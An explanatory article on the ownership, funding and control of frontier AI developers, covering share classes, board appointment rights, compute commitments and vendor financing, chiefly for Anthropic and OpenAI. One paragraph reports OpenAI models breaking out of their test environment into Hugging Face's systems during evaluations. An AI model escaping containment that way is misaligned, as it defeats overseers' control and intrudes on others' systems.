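# Who owns, funds and controls frontier AI: money, training data and standards

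## What it takes to build a frontier model, and what control of it means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models of its time. As of December 2026, about ten companies train models at or near that level. The American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The company that trains a model is its developer.

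No developer has everything it needs. Most buy or rent chips and data centres from other companies, several could not pay for them without outside investors, and all train on text that other people wrote. Governments, courts and stock exchanges also impose rules on them. Who controls frontier AI therefore depends on which decision is being made. For example, the person who can dismiss a chief executive may have no claim on the profits, and the computers that will run the next model may belong to a company with no say over the board.

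### From money to release

Developing a frontier model starts with money, and investors rarely provide it without conditions. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI either reaching a technological milestone or holding an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI has since filed confidentially for an IPO, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported combined gross proceeds of about $119.5 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares to seven chip and technology companies.

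Much of the money goes on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Developers reserve it years ahead through purchase commitments, which oblige them to buy it whether or not their revenue grows as planned. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter analysis of the company's final prospectus, Zinner (2026) counted roughly $900 billion of such obligations, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A supplier can decline an order, deliver late or ask for payment in advance, and it can also be a competitor. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models and has a contract to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*).

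The developer then gathers data. Crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages and copy them, collect most of the raw text. Developers add books, computer code, licensed archives, records from their own products and text generated by other models. Website owners can block crawlers, and publishers can sell licences, attach conditions to them, or sue over copying they did not permit. In the United States, the outcome of such a suit often depends on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent.

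Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. This error is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is small. The software adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and whoever operates the data centre could interrupt it. The developer's own managers decide nearly everything else. The product is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

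After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks with results a computer can check, such as programming problems. Much of the model's character comes from this stage, including what it refuses to do. Outside firms supply many of the examples, raters and tasks. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which is called distillation. The other model's developer can forbid this in its terms of use, but enforcing the ban is harder.

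Testing runs alongside training and intensifies before release. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and may invite outside organizations, called evaluators, to test a model. Evaluators depend on the developer for access unless a law or contract guarantees it. Someone inside the company needs the authority to act on a bad result. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company also has this authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. The group could find no public account of when or why.

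Test results can also affect earlier stages, such as training. During evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 18 August OpenAI announced it was slowing its training because of that incident and a preliminary finding that its next model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later.

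A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on computers it owns or rents and sell access, which lets it change the terms or withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Cloud companies that resell a model can set conditions on its sale, and governments can restrict who may buy it.

The same company can be involved in several of these stages. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, sells it computing services and trains models that compete with it. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. This revenue is separate from any gain Microsoft makes as a shareholder, through dividends or a rise in the value of its stake in OpenAI.

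### Four kinds of control

Economic rights give a shareholder a claim on a company's profits and value, but not necessarily any influence over its models. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, on Zinner's reading of the prospectus, and neither has a vote on general matters.

Voting power is the share of votes a shareholder can cast. Shareholders use it mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Companies separate votes from profits by issuing more than one class of shares, each with its own rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before its IPO, describes five classes. Only one was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

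The right to elect directors can also be separate from the general shareholder vote. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the shares and the OpenAI Foundation held 26%. The Foundation has the slightly smaller stake, but it appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

A company's legal form partly determines what its directors may do. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. This lets directors accept lower profits for that purpose, but the public has little power to make them do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance.

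Contractual rights can bind either side of an agreement. A lender may demand repayment, a chip maker may release money only as the developer installs its chips, and a landlord may act when rent goes unpaid. Contracts can also restrain investors. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that a clause caps Google's holding in Anthropic at 15%. How much power such rights give depends on the other side's alternatives. A cloud company's threat to stop supplying compute matters far more to a developer in the middle of a training run with no other supplier than to one with three others. There is less evidence that suppliers use this threat than that they could. Zinner found contractual rights of this sort at Anthropic, but noted that their existence does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

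Outside rules apply to a developer no matter who owns its shares. They include statutes, court rulings, stock exchange requirements and conditions that officials attach to an approval. California's law SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that breaks its own framework risks penalties. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI reorganise only after it had made 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. Outside rules also include technical standards, which are published, agreed specifications for how to build, manage or measure something. Companies may generally ignore a standard until a law, a regulator or a large customer gives them a reason to follow it.

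### Thirty per cent of the profits and no vote

These rights can be split among different holders, as in an invented company, Alder AI. Alder has 1 billion shares with a claim on profits. A cloud company holds 300 million as Class N shares, which have no vote, and public investors hold the other 700 million as Class A shares, with one vote each. The founders hold a single Class F share, which pays nothing, but Alder's charter fixes its weight at 50.1% of the general vote. A trust holds a Class T share, which also pays nothing and whose only power is to elect four of the seven directors. The general vote fills the other three seats.

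| Holder | Share of profits | General votes | Directors it can elect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company (Class N) | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| Public investors (Class A) | 70% | 49.9% | 0 |
| Founders (Class F) | 0% | 50.1% | 3 |
| Trust (Class T) | 0% | 0% | 4 |

The cloud company owns nearly a third of Alder but cannot elect any directors. The founders hold shares that carry no right to profits but give them enough votes to win every general vote. The trust chooses most of the board, although it has no right to profits and no say in general votes.

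Now suppose Alder needs more money and sells 250 million new Class A shares. The cloud company still has 300 million shares, but the total is now 1,250 million, so its part of the profits falls from 30% to 24%. This fall in an existing holder's percentage when a company issues new shares is called dilution. It doesn't necessarily make the holder poorer. If the shares were worth $100 each before the sale and the buyers pay $100, Alder's value rises from $100 billion to $125 billion, and the cloud company's stake is still worth $30 billion. A fund with 70 million Class A shares has its part of the general vote diluted too, from 4.99% to about 3.7%, but the founders keep 50.1% however many Class A shares Alder sells, because the charter sets their weight as a percentage.

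If the cloud company also rents Alder its chips, it has a form of control that the table leaves out. The lease may let it switch off the machines if Alder misses a payment, and neither the founders nor the trust could reverse that by a vote. A regulator with the power to forbid a release could also overrule everyone in the table.

Alder's share classes roughly follow Anthropic's, but Anthropic's founders also own ordinary shares, so they do have a claim on profits. Anthropic's charter is also more complicated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

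Dilution has also reduced stakes in OpenAI, which has a different structure. Microsoft held about 32.5% before the funding rounds that preceded the 2025 reorganisation and about 27% after them, according to The American Bazaar. The Foundation's stake has fallen from 26% to somewhat more than a fifth, based on OpenAI's estimate after the 2026 round that the stake was worth over $180 billion of the company's $852 billion valuation. The Foundation's right to appoint the board does not depend on the size of its stake. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, has been buying its stake in instalments and expected to own about 13% after the last one, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

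### The main developers

Listed American companies must disclose who holds their votes, while private ones can withhold most of this information. The last column of the table gives the date of each entry. Entries from 2024 and 2025 rest on general background rather than late 2026 filings, and later share sales may have made them out of date. The cover of Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows a single class of common stock, so voting power there is proportional to share ownership.

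| Developer | Legal form | Largest holders | Who controls the board | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC, private | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, both since diluted; SoftBank about 13% once fully paid | OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | October 2025, OpenAI; February 2026, SoftBank |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, neither with general votes | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the general vote, where founders have 50.1%, elects three | November 2026, Zinner |
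| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed corporation | Index-fund managers; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin together have a majority of votes | 2025 |
| Meta | Listed corporation | Index-fund managers; Mark Zuckerberg, under 15% of shares | Zuckerberg, with over half the votes | 2026 for Zuckerberg; 2025 for the funds |
| SpaceX (AI division, formerly xAI) | Listed corporation | Elon Musk | Musk, with 85.1% of votes before the June IPO | May 2026, Axios |
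| Microsoft | Listed corporation | Index-fund managers | Shareholders at large; no controlling holder | January 2026 for the share class, Microsoft; 2025 for holders |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Liang | 2025 |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands company, listed in New York and Hong Kong | Dispersed public investors | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, can nominate a majority of directors | 2025 |
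| Moonshot | Private Chinese company | Founder Yang Zhilin and investors, among them Alibaba with about 36% in 2024 | Unclear from public information | 2024 |
| Mistral | Private French company | Its founders; chip-equipment maker ASML, about 11% | Unclear from public information | September 2025 |

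## How frontier development is paid for

Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for their models with profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on. They sell shares, borrow, rent machines that lenders have paid for, and charge customers for using their models. The providers of this money get anything from a permanent claim on profits to only the service they bought.

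### What each provider gets

When a parent company pays for frontier development, its managers set the budget and its board approves the largest sums, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. Alphabet's shareholders, for example, have a claim on the whole group's profits, so they cannot invest in its search engine without also investing in its AI models.

A developer without a parent company usually starts by selling new shares privately to a small number of buyers, such as venture capital firms, suppliers and sovereign funds. The negotiated share price implies a valuation for the whole company. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which included the new money, so the buyers received about 6.7% of the company. Private investors can bargain for conditions, as Amazon did for most of its OpenAI investment, but they may wait years before they can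 sell their shares.

Buyers in an IPO can sell the next day, but they must accept the company's existing charter. At Anthropic, that charter lets the founders outvote them. Buyers also get more information, because listed American companies must publish accounts every quarter.

Lenders are owed interest and repayment by a set date. They have no votes and don't share in the gains if the company thrives, but they are repaid before shareholders if it fails. Large listed companies borrow by selling bonds to many investors. A young company with losses would have to offer a high interest rate on bonds, so developers often rely on private credit, loans negotiated directly with investment funds and insurers and usually secured by equipment or buildings.

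*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes one such loan. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created only for this deal. The company buys enough of Google's AI chips to draw more than a gigawatt of power and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the investors, who can claim the chips if the rent stops. The investors last in line for repayment put up $4.5 billion and earn 8.5%. Those ahead of them also have a guarantee from the chip supplier Broadcom. They earn 5.75% on $24 billion, and on the other $6 billion they earn one percentage point more than US government bonds pay. Separate companies borrowed a further $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's use.

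Leases like these let a developer pay for a data centre in instalments instead of up front, but it cannot cut the payments when business is poor. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Customers ask for nothing except the service. They have no votes and no claim on profits, and most can stop paying whenever they like.

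### What training costs

Outsiders estimate the cost of a training run from the number of calculations it involves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Nvidia's H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Denain and Wu assumed that it ran at 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model improves by trial and error. They then drew values at random 50,000 times to see how much the answer varied.

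The formula gives a rough cost for the largest current models. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour, that comes to about a billion chip-hours and $2.4 billion. The pre-training assumptions give a range of $1.1 billion to $5.3 billion. OpenAI uses newer chips and pays its own prices, so the result is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

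The final training run that produces a released model is a small part of a developer's research spending. Developers also pay for experiments, synthetic data generation and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which final training runs took 9.6%. They made the same estimate for two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending in order to list in Hong Kong. Final runs took 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model and falls to about 12% without it. Three companies are a small sample, and OpenAI's spending has changed greatly since 2024, but a published figure for the cost of training a model probably leaves out most of what its developer spent to produce it. A company that can learn from the leaders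 which ideas work may be able to avoid some of that spending.

Total spending on compute, which includes running models for customers, has grown rapidly. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about as much as Anthropic's total spending in 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

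### Anthropic's accounts

According to Anthropic's filings, its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

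The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributed it largely to computing costs, but the operating loss already includes those, so more than $22 billion must have come from outside normal operations. The most likely cause is an accounting charge on securities that convert into shares, because their recorded cost rises with the company's value. The first half of the year shows the same pattern, with an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. If that explanation is right, most of these losses took no cash out of the company.

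Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, for a total of about $81 billion. The banks managing the sale then bought another 147 million shares under an option, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Suppliers and other technology companies paid $26.0 billion for shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. About $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares. After fees, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, according to Zinner. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this in earlier financing agreements, so the new money was closer to $105 billion.

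Anthropic has made compute commitments of $900.9 billion that run to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) lists the amounts by date, so readers can calculate the yearly averages.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
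| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | about $30 billion |

At the commitments' first-year rate, $117 billion would last about 20 months. But from October 2027, the commitments average as much each year as Anthropic kept from the entire share sale. At those average rates, and without revenue from customers, the money would run out after about 17 months, around the end of February 2028.

Revenue from customers also helps pay for compute. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, equal to $68 billion a year, cash costs other than compute would take about a third of it, leaving some $45 billion a year for compute. The proceeds would then last until about the end of 2028. If revenue instead grew by about 27% a year, and other costs grew at the same rate, Anthropic could meet its present commitments through 2030 without raising more money. These rough estimates leave out taxes, the cash Anthropic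 already had, any further compute it rents at short notice and any new contracts it signs. New contracts are likely, since the reported total rose by $5.5 billion in the eight days between two November filings.

Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, left the total for its leases and purchases blank, and journalists reported different parts of it. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure. Forlini (2026) reported a higher figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. A week later Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion for leases and purchases, including contracts signed after September. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, identified at least $276.2 billion of purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These purchases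 and the $417 billion of leases add up to about $693 billion. The remaining $202 billion or so would be other purchases and later contracts, but this breakdown is approximate because some amounts changed between the filings.

Anthropic may never have to pay some of its $895.4 billion in commitments. Of that total, $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or rights to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining commitments, about $680 billion, would be much harder for Anthropic to escape.

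### OpenAI's slower round

OpenAI has raised comparable sums without a public listing. In March 2026 investors agreed to put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which would give them about 14% of the company once paid in full. Demand for its shares was already weaker than that total suggests. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), published in April and citing Bloomberg, linked this to OpenAI's heavy spending on compute.

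In its next round, in September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors offered less than it had hoped, so it lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that it had about $11 billion by early December. OpenAI extended the round and now expects to hold its IPO in the first half of 2027.

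Investors have become harder to please, although the reduced price is still nearly 50% above March's. Anthropic's listing also lets them compare OpenAI with a rival that has published accounts and a daily share price. The full $20 billion would pay for less than five months of OpenAI's 2026 compute. In the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Parekh (2026) put OpenAI's longer-term compute commitments at $750 billion. The later IPO could also delay Amazon's conditional $35 billion, unless OpenAI reaches the technological milestone first.

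### Paying from profits and bonds

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend far more than either company, and they have large existing businesses to pay for it. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of as much as $740 billion. Axios had reported in April that the largest cloud and data-centre companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion from the trend.

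Most of this comes from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in after its running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending, and a company can pay it to shareholders or save it. In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported that by late October the building boom had made free cash flow negative at Alphabet and Meta. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on its savings, sell bonds, lease more or slow its building.

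Bonds suit companies with controlling founders. Mark Zuckerberg can borrow for Meta's data centres without giving anyone else a vote. Interest payments reduce later profits, and lenders can charge higher interest if they lose confidence. But bondholders have little say over which models Meta trains as long as its other businesses pay the interest.

Only part of the $740 billion goes towards frontier models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It also estimated that the five developers with the most compute, including the AI divisions of Google and Meta, together probably used less than half. The rest serves other cloud customers and products such as advertising.

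The cloud companies also expect to earn much of their money back from developers. Anthropic's $276.2 billion of purchases will be revenue for Google, Amazon and Microsoft as they deliver the capacity. If Anthropic couldn't pay, the three companies would be left with data centres to fill and, in some cases, debts to service.

### Whether revenue can catch up

Critics of the spending point to the mismatch between a developer's bills and its income. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted Anthropic's fixed commitments with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its filing, which described its revenue as "primarily consumption-based" and said that much of it is not covered by long-term contracts.

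Rijo found that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year earlier. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. These figures come from a boom, though, so they are weak evidence of what the same customers would do in a recession or if a rival offered a similar model for half the price.

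The Financial Times estimated that Anthropic would need $602 billion in revenue to justify its $900.9 billion of commitments, assuming a 20% return after tax, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). A 20% return on $900.9 billion is about $180 billion, so the estimate is consistent with a year's revenue at a 30% profit margin. It is almost nine times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate. The test looks too severe because it treats the whole sum as capital already invested. Half of it falls after 2030, and much of it is rent and cloud fees, which Anthropic would deduct as costs. Just covering the average commitments from late 2027 to 2030 would take about $175 billion in revenue a year, around two and a half times the current rate, if other costs kept their present share of revenue.

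The industry as a whole has a similar gap between revenue and spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the whole generative AI market is worth nearly $200 billion a year. The four big technology companies alone plan to spend more than three times that in 2026. Data centres last for years and serve other purposes too, so revenue doesn't have to match spending in the same year, but it does have to keep growing quickly after construction slows.

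The main argument for the spending is how fast revenue has grown. You and Bye calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic together tripled their annualised revenue in 2024, more than quadrupled it in 2025, and raised it from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They also argued that sales would keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would adopt the existing ones. Axios reported that despite record spending, the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. Anthropic's accounts support that. The company had reserved too little compute in advance, and the $5.0 billion of compute it bought at short notice helped turn an operating profit into a loss.

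Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Outsiders would need the figures behind that scenario to judge whether Anthropic could meet commitments of $900 billion under it. Lenders have shown some confidence in the company. Epoch AI noted that investors supplied nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. But suppliers guaranteed most of the chip loan, so only the investors behind the last $4.5 billion relied mainly on Anthropic and the resale value of its machines.

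How soon Anthropic reaches the $175 billion revenue rate depends on how quickly its growth slows. Its revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by 47% between the second and third. At 47% a quarter, it would pass that rate within nine months. At 20% a year, which would still be fast for a company of its size, it would take more than five years. The heaviest payments begin in late 2027.

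## Chip and cloud suppliers as shareholders and lenders

Much of what Anthropic owes for compute will go to companies that also own its shares or lend to it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell it computing capacity and hold stakes in it. Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, leases it equipment and has agreed to finance part of the rent. A supplier that lends to a customer or buys its shares is providing vendor financing. OpenAI has similar arrangements with Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Critics call such deals circular finance because a supplier's money can come back to it as sales.

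### One dollar through the loop

Suppose a cloud company pays one dollar for new shares in a developer, and the developer spends that dollar on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company has its dollar back, records it as revenue and still holds the shares. If other investors later pay a higher price for the developer's shares, the cloud company can revalue its stake and report a gain without selling any of it.

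Anthropic's share price gives an idea of how large the gain can be. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. Investors in the private round of May and June 2026 paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, and the IPO price in November was $83. A supplier that invested a dollar in that round and got it back through sales to Anthropic could therefore have reported a dollar of revenue and a gain of 41 cents on its shares.

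The supplier isn't $1.41 better off, because it had to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity behind the service. In effect it has swapped computing for shares, and whether that was a good trade depends on the price it gets for the shares when it sells them.

Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its Anthropic holdings in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*. By the end of September, Amazon valued those holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years.

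Such valuations are imprecise. Most of Amazon's holding then consisted of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them on the same day at $130.5 billion. The rise in the notes' value made Amazon look richer and Anthropic look less profitable. Cape Fear Advisors found that it led to $94.3 billion of charges for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026, about nine-tenths of the company's net loss for the period.

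### Rent paid in notes

The largest loan agreement among Anthropic's filed contracts is with Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes its terms. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of the quarterly rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for chips. Anthropic can't draw the money as cash. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the principal instead of collecting it in cash each quarter, so later interest accrues on a larger debt.

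With quarterly compounding at a yearly rate *r*, a debt grows over *t* years to:

principal × (1 + *r*/4)^(4*t*)

For example, $1 billion of notes left untouched for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. Issuing them in a breach period would therefore cost Anthropic about $335 million more per $1 billion borrowed.

Anthropic has a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of Google's AI chips, known as tensor processing units (TPUs), according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. Broadcom could finance up to $42 billion of the rent, about a third, through notes that can convert into Anthropic shares. It may bring in another lender to provide the money. Anthropic did not expect to issue any notes before its IPO.

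Certain defaults, including some missed payments, could make much of Anthropic's remaining rent due at once and also limit its use of the notes to pay that rent. Anthropic has also put cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit.

Broadcom takes considerable risks too. It expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027, and it guarantees most of a separate loan that paid for a gigawatt of Google's chips for Anthropic's use. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, called that guarantee a risky way to increase sales. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose its customer, its rent and the value of its notes at once. It would also lose on the roughly $1 billion of Anthropic shares it bought in November.

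### Money that depends on revenue and chips

Google's financing of Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. The agreement let Anthropic request up to $20 billion more by December 2030 if it met conditions in some compute contracts and targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic reported that it had historically exceeded these targets, but it blacked them out in the filed contract. Rijo put the conditional sum at $30 billion. Google's $10 billion share purchase alongside the IPO counted towards its commitment, leaving another $10 billion by Zinner's figures.

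Amazon and AMD have both agreed to provide more money as Anthropic uses more of their products. In April, Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It paid $2.5 billion of this at the IPO, before the milestones required it, so the first $2.5 billion that the milestones unlock will bring Anthropic no new money, as Zinner explained.

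When Amazon's older notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the principal by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements, instead of waiting for Anthropic to repay it in cash.

Anthropic has promised its suppliers much more money than they have promised in return. The last column of the table uses Cape Fear Advisors' calculation of each commitment's average annual value compared with the supplier's total revenue.

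| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Share of supplier's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | 2.1% |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion | Five years | 39% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 63% |
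| Akamai, a cloud company | $11.6 billion | Seven years | 39% |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the agreed minimums even if it uses less capacity. It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could comfortably survive without Anthropic's business, but SpaceX and Broadcom would find that much harder.

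SpaceX's contracts are also easier to leave. Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month when SpaceX filed for its own IPO in May, and Zinner expected this to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, due in December. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could then withdraw machines from Anthropic, a competitor, in about three months, but it would lose a customer worth more than half its revenue. Anthropic would have the same three months to find replacements.

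### Amazon's 14.6% and its 12% cap

Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic and Google's 13.4% are non-voting Class N shares. These usually convert to voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon could therefore sell its stake to someone who can vote it, but even if one buyer took the whole stake, the founders would still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

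Amazon's stake in Anthropic seems to exceed a limit in its contract. Zinner found that the agreements cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, and that each investor can waive its own cap. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the cap restricts how many notes Amazon can convert into shares, and that Amazon chose not to waive it for the IPO. Yet Amazon converted some notes at the IPO and ended up well above 12%.

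The share counts suggest an explanation. Lichtenberg reported that Amazon held 1.94 billion shares after the IPO and would have 3.48 billion if it converted everything. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put the notes' full claim at 1.84 billion shares. That leaves about 1.64 billion other shares, so about 300 million of the shares Amazon held after the IPO came from converting notes. Anthropic then had roughly 13.3 billion shares outstanding, so the 1.64 billion alone would have been 12.3% of the total, leaving no room to convert any notes.

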